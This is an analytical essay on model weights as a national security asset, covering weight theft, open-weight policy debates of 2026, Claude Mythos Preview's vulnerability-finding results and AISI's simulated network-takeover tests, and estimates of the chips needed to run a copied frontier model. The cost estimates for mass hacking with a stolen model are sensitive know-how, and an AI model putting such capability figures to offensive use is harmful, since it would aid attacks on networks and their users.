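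Chip controls can be useful even when some chips get through. If customs officers seize half the chips that smugglers send, the buyer gets only half the computing power. But if a developer blocks nine out of ten attempts to copy its weight file, the one thief who succeeds has the whole file and can make unlimited copies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. That is a serious enforcement failure, but someone still had to pay for each chip, and every chip that inspectors stop reduces the number in use.

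Hackers who break into a data centre can use its chips only until the owner notices and locks them out, but they keep any weight file they have copied. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal which models are on its machines. Nobody has a list of who holds the Mixtral 8x7B model, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that the system's design prevents any one party from controlling it.

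### Source code and compiled programs

Source code is the text that programmers write, and a person can read it, find a mistake and correct one line. The code that trains a model can be very short; microgpt is 200 lines. A frontier developer's code is much longer and contains valuable know-how, but a competitor who stole it would still have to collect the data and pay for the training run to get a model. Someone who steals the weights has a working model at once.

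A compiler translates a program's source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run and people can barely read. Export law also makes this distinction, using the term "object code" for the compiled form. In *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy applied the idea to neural networks. He treated the training data and architecture as the source code, training as compiling, and the finished network as the binary. On this view, weights are like a compiled program because they are ready to run, reveal little about how they work, and are separate from the material used to make them.

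This likeness is central to a dispute over what "open source" should mean for AI. Open-source developers traditionally publish their work in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, holds that weights do not meet this requirement without the training code and detailed information about the data. In a straw poll on its forum, in the thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, 13 of 15 people said a practitioner would modify the training data rather than the weights. The poll was small and its respondents follow licensing debates, so they are not a representative sample of AI engineers, most of whom adapt existing models by changing the weights.

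The comparison between weights and a compiled program fails mainly because weights are far easier to modify in practice. Adding a substantial feature to a program is very hard with only the binary, and one wrong byte can crash it. Fine-tuning a model takes very little computing compared with the original training, and a model usually still works after someone has rounded off every number in it. Removing half of a word processor's code would break it, but Karpathy points out that an engineer can remove half of a network's channels, retrain it, and get a network that runs twice as fast and works slightly worse.

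People who consider the weights the preferred form for modifying a model also argue that retraining from scratch is extremely expensive and that nobody would call it a modification. The usual reply is that a binary wouldn't become source code even if the program were very expensive to compile. Both sides have a point, because the preferred form depends on the change. You would want the weights to teach a model to read X-rays, but you would need the training data to find out what the model would be like if it had never seen a certain set of documents.

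Weights also differ from compiled software in how hard they are to reproduce. Compiling takes little computation, and the same source code and compiler normally produce the same program, so software companies have long guarded their source code and sold binaries by the million. Training is the expensive step in making a model, and two runs from the same code can turn out differently. A competitor would therefore find the weights, which correspond to the binary, the hardest part to reproduce. Weights are also more portable than most binaries, since the arithmetic is the same on any make of chip.

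Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) draws on the history of open-source software, noting that its pioneers let developers everywhere study, modify and improve software that now supports most of the internet. People can also use, share and modify open weights, but studying them is much harder, because volunteers can't look for a hidden flaw by reading 2.8 trillion numbers as they would source code. The letter's points about cost and wide adoption therefore apply well to open weights, but its point about public scrutiny applies only partly. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to sorting AI into "open" and "closed" at all, a habit they trace to open-source software and consider a dangerous oversimplification.

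### Uranium, bomb designs and bombs

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually also propose an institution. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested something like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Whether the comparison works depends on which part of AI corresponds to which part of a bomb.

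The nuclear comparison works best for chips. An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI training to uranium enrichment. Both are slow and expensive, use specialised equipment that few can make, and have products with peaceful and harmful uses. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59. But chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports won't find them.

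In this analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Centrifuges would have been a fairer comparison, since a chip can do nothing dangerous without a model.

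The finished model would then correspond to enriched uranium, but unlike uranium, it can be copied. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which is a good indication of its purpose because most reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. No comparable measurement exists for a weight file. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while methods for interpreting neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that the whole field would accept. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than verifying past nuclear agreements. But that conclusion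 concerns AI development on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and examine, and is much less helpful for controlling a file that already exists.

Nuclear inspectors also watch a country's "breakout time", the minimum it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The equivalent for a frontier model includes months of training, but a country that obtains a copy of the weights needs only the time to transfer the file and set up machines to run it.

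A weapon design seems a better match for weights, because it too is information. In the 1970s, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper for a physics course. CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* quotes his conclusion that "almost any intelligent person could" do it. Phillips could not build the bomb because he had no plutonium, and the lack of material has protected the world more reliably than secrecy has. Weights have no such protection, because they run on general-purpose chips that commercial data centres rent out by the hour. The appendix on uranium also finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, because a person with moderate expertise could use them to bypass the computing that training requires.

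*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing AI competition between the great powers, recommends treating advanced chips like enriched uranium but compares weights to a bioweapon "cookbook", which anyone can exploit indefinitely once it is public. The cookbook is a better analogy for weights than uranium is, though someone with a cookbook still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

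Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compares the theft of a future, far more powerful model to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, rather than just the designs. Unlike the other comparisons, this one reflects the fact that the thief gets the finished product. But a copied model needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs, whereas a bomb already contains its plutonium. The model can also be used for years and copied again, while a bomb works only once.

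AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium, and that its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. The point about inputs is entirely right for weights but too strong for chips, which leak but are still scarce. The point about value damages the nuclear comparison most, because a bomb built to a 1945 design would still make any country a nuclear power, while few governments today would value a language model from 2020 highly.

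Economically, a weight file is more like a Hollywood film than anything in a nuclear arsenal. Both can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and both can leak as files that anyone can copy. But a pirated film only provides entertainment, while a copied frontier model can be used for work on software, research or weapons, on as many machines as the person who copied it can find.

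## Three views of what weights are worth to a country

Governments have three broad choices about model weights. They can guard them, concentrate on the chips and know-how that produce and run them, or encourage companies to give them away. Each choice has serious advocates, who argued with one another in public in July 2026.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the debate. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model "rattled Silicon Valley" by coming close to the best American models. Reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The first version, on NVIDIA's website, had 25 signatories. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open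 weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77, and the list on Microsoft's website later passed 270. Anthropic did not sign, and some people took this as support for a ban. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply.

### Guarding the file

The case for treating weights as the thing to guard has four premises:

1. The finished file holds the results of the whole investment, so whoever copies it gets them almost free.
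2. Nobody can take back a copy.
3. Whoever has the file can remove the developer's safeguards and use the model unobserved.
4. Some models can do enough harm to threaten a country's security, or soon will.

If all this is true, a government should help developers protect their best weights from theft, and nobody should release the weights of a dangerous model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this case in Situational Awareness (2024), where he wrote that a rival could match "your trillions of dollars and your smartest minds and your decades of work" by stealing one file. He was referring to future models, and thought that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not do much for China.

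Aschenbrenner feared the theft of a model that could do AI research itself. A thief could run many copies of it to build a better model, then use that one to build the next. This weakens the usual reassurance that a stolen model soon falls behind. The thief would need an enormous cluster, and Aschenbrenner thought China might well be able to build bigger ones than the United States could. Even if the United States stayed ahead, he argued, theft could cut its lead from a year or two to a month or two, leaving no time to make the most powerful systems safe. He wanted the government to help with security because no company could manage the scale required alone, and he recommended RAND's study of weight security as the best public guide to what it would take.

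*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also places the main danger in models that developers have built but not yet released. A spy can steal such a model even while the company keeps it off the market.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang care more about who gets the file. They think great powers can deter one another because each could sabotage the other's AI projects by hacking them or, as a last resort, bombing the data centres. They consider terrorists much harder to deter, and think the only safe course is for states to keep both advanced chips and the most dangerous weights away from them. On this account the United States and China have a common interest in guarding weights, whereas Aschenbrenner describes a race between them.

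Amodei accepts the premises about recall and safeguards, writing in his reply for Anthropic that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme.

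Yet the same premises lead him to oppose a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses", so a rule that binds only legitimate businesses would leave the dangerous users with their copies. A government would have to act before release to make a difference, and Amodei wants mandatory tests at that stage for biological, cyber and alignment risks, covering all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would join because it has as much to fear from biological weapons as anyone.

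### What Claude Mythos changed

Much of the argument about dangerous models used to rest on forecasts. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the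 Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws to let someone with ordinary user access take complete control of a machine.

Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks by itself, potentially within minutes or hours. Experts need a lot of time to do this, and attackers have historically exploited just 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. Mythos could therefore put high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeats Anthropic's account of engineers with no security training who asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

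The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of these abilities, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first was a set of "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

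When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system.

Bloomberg Government's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reports that fears about Anthropic's new models dominated conversations among finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, a week after the announcement.

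The episode shows what a developer can do while it holds the only copy. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Since October it has offered later models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. If someone had stolen the file in April, the thief could have started looking for flaws on the same day as the defenders, and Anthropic could not have revoked the thief's access.

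But protecting one company's file does not keep the ability rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished AISI's first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cited GPT-5.5, which equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as a reason to worry less about Mythos. The same results could equally be a reason to worry about GPT-5.5. Goldstein expects containment to fail, partly because leading companies usually reproduce one another's abilities within months.

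The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to the whole approach of export controls and restricted releases. It argues that these measures could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and draw money and political attention away from repairing the weak systems that make such attacks so dangerous.

### Counting chips and know-how

People who think that chips and know-how decide national power start from what has to happen after someone gets hold of a file:

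1. A model is useful only while it runs, so a country's benefit from it depends on how much computing power the country has.
2. This matters more as models improve their answers by spending more computation on each one.
3. A file stays as it was on the day someone copied it, while developers with chips and know-how go on to build better models.
4. The best chips are scarce, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply.

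On this view, a government should worry less about who has a copy of today's best model than about who can run millions of copies and train the next one.

Lennart Heim, who was leading work on computing power at the think tank RAND, gives the clearest statement of this view. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. The prediction was a little early, since K3 was still only approaching them in July 2026. But Heim argues that a match would be less informative than it seems. A benchmark compares one copy of a model with one copy of another, but it doesn't measure how many copies each country can run, for how many workers, or how long each copy can spend on a problem. Heim calls the comparison a "snapshot" that "misses the bigger picture", because America's real advantage is that it owns "far more,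 and more advanced, AI chips". RAND republished the essay as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

AISI's tests of Mythos show why the amount of computing used on each task matters. The institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the simulated attack, and the model's results were still improving at that limit. Anthropic charged 25 dollars per million tokens read and 125 dollars per million written, so one full-length attempt would have cost a customer between 2,500 and 12,500 dollars, depending on the mix. Someone with a stolen copy would not pay Anthropic's prices, but would need chips to do the same work. A criminal gang with one target could afford that, but computing power would limit an intelligence service that wanted to attack ten thousand networks at once.

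Epoch AI's formula for a model's output, which multiplies the effects of training and running, gives some support to both views. In the earlier example, a copy of the leading developer's file raised a country's output a hundredfold but still left it with a hundredth of the developer's. Aschenbrenner would stress the gain and Heim the remaining gap. Which matters more depends on what a government fears, since it may tolerate a rival army with a hundredth of its own capacity but not a terrorist group with that much.

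The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied similar reasoning to theft. Its *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets from American companies and still lags by three to six months through 2028. The paper's explanation is "In a word: compute". The scenario describes what the group expects and can't confirm the assumptions behind it, but it does show that people can take theft very seriously and still think that chips settle the outcome.

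Amodei belongs with them when he writes about rival states. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. That danger is the same whether or not the weights are open. He points out that the worst such model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. His main remedy is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, because he thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

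Amodei admits that distillation weakens this plan. Distilling American models takes much less computing than training from scratch, so Chinese developers can build better models than their own chips would ordinarily allow. He thinks this can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. He also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation.

Techniques may be worth even more than chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that better techniques were cutting the computing needed for a given result about threefold every year. At that rate, a two-year lead in techniques is worth as much as a cluster ten times larger. He guessed that American export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, a disadvantage that one year's worth of leaked techniques would cancel out. So although he wanted extreme security for the weights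 of future models, he thought secret techniques needed it years earlier.

### Giving the file away

The third group thinks a country gains more by spreading weights than by holding on to them. Their case has these premises:

1. A country gets most of the benefit of AI by using it widely, and owning the single best model matters less.
2. Free weights speed this up, because users pay only to run the model.
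3. Open weights keep users from depending on a few suppliers.
4. Broad access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.
5. A country whose models others build on gains influence over standards and markets abroad.

The July letter is mainly about the first four. Its signatories write that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI spreads into every sector, including factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Few tasks there need the most capable model. An organisation that can choose among open-weight models can use a small, specialised one for routine work and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems. It can also keep its data on its own machines and adapt the model to its needs, without fear that a supplier will change the terms.

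On security, Microsoft and the other signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". Flaws are more likely to come to light in a model that thousands of independent researchers can examine.

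Amodei agrees with much of this, including the benefits for access and customer control. He rejects the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. The answer probably differs by field, because a company can often fix a software flaw within days of hearing about it, but nobody can make people immune to a new disease that quickly. Even in software, old systems in power stations and waterworks may go unpatched for years.

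The two sides are closer on policy than the accusations of July 2026 suggested, since neither wants to ban open weights as a category. They differ over timing: the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. If "demonstrated" includes a demonstration in a laboratory, the two sides barely disagree. If it means harm that has already happened, then by the signatories' own concession the file would already be out of anyone's control. Amodei's proposal would fall more heavily on open weights even if the rule were worded the same for both, because a closed model that fails a test can still go to a few trusted users, as Mythos did, while an open-weight model that fails can't be released at all.

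The White House had already made the argument about influence abroad in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It reasoned that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It wanted the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values", but left each developer to decide whether to release its weights.

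China's leader speaks about openness in more universal terms. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at a conference in Shanghai a week before the letter, Xi (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and described China as a provider of "international public goods relating to AI". He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", almost certainly a reference to American export controls. His specific promises were 5,000 places on training programmes for developing countries, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries; the weights come from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

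In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), the German broadcaster DW describes this language as an argument for Beijing's vision of global governance. Wang Jian, the engineer who founded Alibaba's cloud business, makes a more modest case. According to *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (Jiang, 2026), he thinks that treating AI as a contest between China and the United States is too simple, and that people should instead ask whose AI does more for everyone else.

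China may also gain at home. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which Chinese manufacturers put AI to work in their factories, the factories generate data that nobody else has, and developers use the data to improve the models. Open models speed up the cycle because they lower the computing power a factory needs to start. Beijing encourages it by letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Chip controls mainly affect the training of frontier models, so they do little to slow the cycle. The commission regards this as a gap in American policy, and the cycle is a serious challenge to the idea that chips decide national power.

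A start-up in Ohio gets a cheap model whether the weights come from Meta or from Moonshot, so the United States can get the benefits of wide use without releasing any weights itself. Only the argument about standards and influence depends on whether the weights are American or Chinese. The July letter doesn't separate the two arguments, understandably, because its signatories wanted to protect both their access to Chinese models and their freedom to publish American ones.

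### Mixed views and commercial interests

Most of these people and governments hold more than one view. Amodei wants to control chips because of rival states, worries that terrorists could use released weights that can't be recalled, and calls harmless open-weight models a public good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would guard both chips and dangerous weights. The AI Action Plan promoted open models and promised stricter enforcement of chip export controls. These policies are consistent if chips matter most, since a country that leads in chips can share its weights without giving up its main advantage.

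The signatories of the July letter have much to gain from open weights. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out computing power, and can charge for running models they did not pay to train. Companies such as Replit and Perplexity build products on top of models, so free weights lower their costs. Andreessen Horowitz and other venture capital firms that invest in such companies also signed. ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, a start-up lobby group, as saying a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

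Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain, because both companies make their money from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that by signing they left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on". Signing required little of them, because the letter's signatories ask the government not to restrict open weights but do not commit to releasing their own.

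Eight of the eleven organisations that joined Anthropic's Mythos project in April, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike, also signed the letter in July. They had been willing to use a dangerous model that Anthropic withheld from the public. That is compatible with signing the letter, since most open-weight models are much less capable than Mythos, but it suggests that many signatories would accept some limit for the most dangerous models. Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang was running when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also signed.

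Anthropic has just as much at stake. Kahn (2026) wrote in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that it was on course for 65 billion dollars in annual revenue, and Axios reported that it was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. That revenue depends on customers paying for hosted access when free weights are available. Amodei points out that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, and says this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban counts in his favour, but chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and chip controls would close a market to NVIDIA.

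Critics have also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) notes that the company had made the same argument as the letter in June, when Washington pulled its model Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, Revell (2026) reports that the critics included Alex Karp, whose company Palantir signed the letter. Every side has a lot of money at stake, so knowing who holds a view is little help in deciding whether it is right.

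### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of them about facts.

| Question | Guard the file | Count chips and know-how | Give the file away |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does a copy need? | Little enough for a dangerous group to find | So much that a country short of chips gains only a little | Little enough for ordinary companies and hospitals |
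| How fast does a copy lose its value? | Slowly, especially if it can help build its successor | Within months | Fast enough that new releases have to keep coming |
| Can anyone contain the file, or what it can do? | Yes, with much better security | For a while, but chips are easier to contain | No, or only at too high a price |
| Can law control weights? | Yes, if it acts before release | It works better on chips | It would mostly burden honest users |
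| What does sharing bring a country? | Little that hosted access could not | Some benefit, limited by how many chips the users have | Wide use at home and influence abroad |

The arguments for guarding weights and for sharing them both depend on copies being cheap to run. If running a frontier model takes a large data centre, a stolen file is less dangerous and a free one is less useful, which weakens both arguments and strengthens Heim's position.

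The answers also affect one another. If a copy loses most of its value in six months, six months of security is enough to protect a lead over a rival state. Protection against terrorists has to last longer, because a model that can help make a pandemic virus remains just as dangerous after a better model appears. A government could therefore reasonably decide that most weights are safe to share within a year but that a few should never be shared.

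## How much computing power a copied file needs

Anyone who holds a weight file needs enough fast memory to load the model and enough speed to answer everyone who uses it. The memory needed to load the model is fixed, and one modern server has enough for even the largest open-weight models, but the speed needed grows with every user and task. People who want to guard weights tend to picture a holder with just enough memory to load the model, while people who count chips picture a whole country trying to use it at once.

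### Enough memory

An accelerator works on weights that sit in fast memory beside the processor, since fetching them from a disk for every token would be hopelessly slow. The smallest workable number of accelerators, rounded up, is therefore:

accelerators = (file size + working data) ÷ memory per accelerator

The working data is mostly the "KV cache", intermediate results that the machine stores for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache for an 8,000-token conversation at about 0.28 gigabytes with Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter model. At 128,000 tokens it would be about 4.5 gigabytes, so a few long sessions need little memory but hundreds need a lot.

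Kimi K3's file is 1,561 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory:

1,561 ÷ 288 ≈ 5.4

Six B300s would hold the weights, but B300s normally come in servers of eight, which leaves about 743 gigabytes for working data. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, reports that the file is 25 gigabytes too big for the combined 1,536 gigabytes of eight older B200s, so a holder who uses B200s needs a second server. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used open-source program for running models, gives the same minimums of 8 B300s or 16 B200s.

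Older chips also work. Dividing the file's size by the memory of one H100 gives a minimum of 20 chips, but the set-up in Spheron's guide uses 32 because each chip keeps its own copy of the parts of the network that every token passes through. By the same calculation, the file would fit on 13 of Huawei's 910C chips, which have 128 gigabytes of memory each, according to Epoch AI.

In November 2026, an eight-B300 server cost about $54 an hour on Spheron's spot market, where the owner can take the machine back without notice. A small company or any government can afford that.

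### Enough speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the machine has to move weights from memory to the arithmetic units. A B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, so a server of eight can read 64. Reading K3's whole file takes about 24 milliseconds, which allows about 41 rounds a second. Each round can produce a token for every request in progress, because the chip can use a weight for all of them once it has fetched it. With 64 requests at once, the server should manage about:

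41 × 64 ≈ 2,600 tokens per second

Spheron measured 2,073 tokens a second on such a server with K3.1 Pro, whose file is the same size. Divided among 64 requests, that gives each user about 32 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. The theoretical limit is somewhat higher than 2,600 tokens a second, because 64 requests don't use every expert in every round.

At two operations per active weight, the server's processors could in principle do the arithmetic for about 500,000 tokens a second, but they spend most of their time waiting for memory. A chip's arithmetic speed, the usual measure of computing power in export rules, is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will run a large model.

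Other published measurements vary widely. The cloud company Lambda got 298 tokens a second from 16 B200s. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested K3 on recorded coding sessions, in which an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) rereads a long history before each short reply. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip, but that figure counts tokens read as well as written, and most of what an agent reads comes from its cache.

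| Hardware | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | 64 | 2,073 written | Spheron |
| 8 GB300s | 1 | 111 written | vLLM |
| 8 GB300s, with a draft model | 1 | 331 written | vLLM |
| 16 B200s | 32 | 298 written | Lambda |
| 32 H100s | 4 | 14 written | Spheron |
| 8 B300s, coding agents | about 10 sessions | 48,700 read and written | SemiAnalysis |

The draft model in the third row is a small model that predicts several tokens ahead. K3 checks these predictions in a single round and keeps the ones consistent with its own, so it generates text faster with no loss of quality.

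A holder with few users pays more for each token, because fewer requests share each reading of the weights. A single request needs only a few experts in each round, but about a hundred requests between them need most of the experts, and after that extra users add very little to the reading of weights. Epoch AI works this out for K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For B users at once, where B is about 100 or more, the time needed to finish all the answers, in milliseconds, is the larger of these two:

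memory: 869 + 0.5B

arithmetic: 1.5B

With 100 users, each would wait about 0.92 seconds, and with 870, about 1.3 seconds. The rack's output rises about sixfold, while each answer takes only about 40 per cent longer. Beyond about 870 users, the rack's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and extra users slow everyone down. Epoch AI then allowed for draft models and for the inefficiency of real machines, which it estimated from 111 measured runs, and arrived at about 400,000 output tokens a second per rack.

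### A team, a ministry and an economy

How many accelerators would a holder of K3.1 Pro need? The answer depends on these assumptions:

- Each eight-B300 server writes 2,073 tokens a second, as Spheron measured.
- Someone who uses the model to answer questions asks 20 a day and gets 1,000 tokens back each time. The average answer in the usage data that Epoch AI cites is about 800 tokens. K3 always reasons before it answers, so 1,000 may be low.
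- Someone who works with agents uses a million output tokens a day. That is Epoch AI's estimate for Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting input and output.
- The machines have to get through a full day's demand in eight hours, with no spares for breakdowns.

| User | Output tokens per second | Servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team looking for software flaws | up to 2,073 | 1 | 8 |
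| Ministry of 10,000, asking questions | 6,900 | 4 | 32 |
| Ministry of 10,000, working with agents | 347,000 | 168 | 1,344 |
| 100 million people, asking questions | 69 million | 33,500 | 268,000 |
| 100 million people, working with agents | 3.5 billion | 1.7 million | 13.4 million |

The best guide to the small team's demand is the British AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos, which allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured on agent work, one server processes that many tokens in 34 minutes, enough for about 42 full-length attempts a day. Each attempt would cost about 31 dollars at Spheron's spot price. These figures assume that the stolen model is about as large as K3. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Mythos, but even if it were five times as large as K3, the team would need only 40 accelerators.

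An intelligence service would need about 1,900 accelerators to make one such attempt on each of 10,000 networks in a day. If three attempts in ten succeed, as they did when the institute first tested Mythos, it would need about 6,000 to expect a success against every network. Buying 6,000 accelerators is a large purchase, but a single big data centre has far more. A shortage of chips therefore limits even mass hacking less than one might expect, although the simulated network, unlike real ones, had no defenders.

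A second calculation also puts the ministry's agent figure at 168 servers. Meta's total works out at about 23.5 million tokens read and written per employee per day. Dividing the ministry's demand at that rate by SemiAnalysis' speed of 48,700 tokens a second per server gives 168. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests the estimate is not wildly off.

The figures for 100 million people are less reliable, because a national service would run full racks with hundreds of users on each. At the speed Epoch AI estimates for K2.6, 100 million people asking questions would need about 12,500 accelerators. If they used agents that read 25,000 tokens per request, they would need about 2 million. Both numbers are probably too low, because K2.6 is about a third of K3's size and Epoch AI's speed comes from a model of the hardware rather than a test of a full rack. But moving from questions to agents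 multiplies the need by about 160, far more than any plausible error in the estimates.

### More tokens for every task

That jump is an example of inference scaling, which means getting better results from a finished model by using more computing power on each task. The model can reason at length before it answers, or try several approaches and keep the best. It can also work as an agent, alone or in a team that divides up the job.

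By 2026 this had changed the work most accelerators do. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that agents now account for most of the traffic on commercial systems. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median request from a coding agent has 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and one in ten has more than 272,000 tokens of input. By comparison, the average input in the usage data behind the 800-token answer is about 6,000 tokens. A single session can include many such requests, and the recordings used in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) run to as many as 200 turns.

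Use is growing fastest among the heaviest users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the amount OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI estimates that global demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold.

If a model needs a hundred million tokens to do its best work, a holder that has the computing power for only one million has a worse model in practice, even with an identical file. This seems to support measuring AI capability by the number of chips a holder has.

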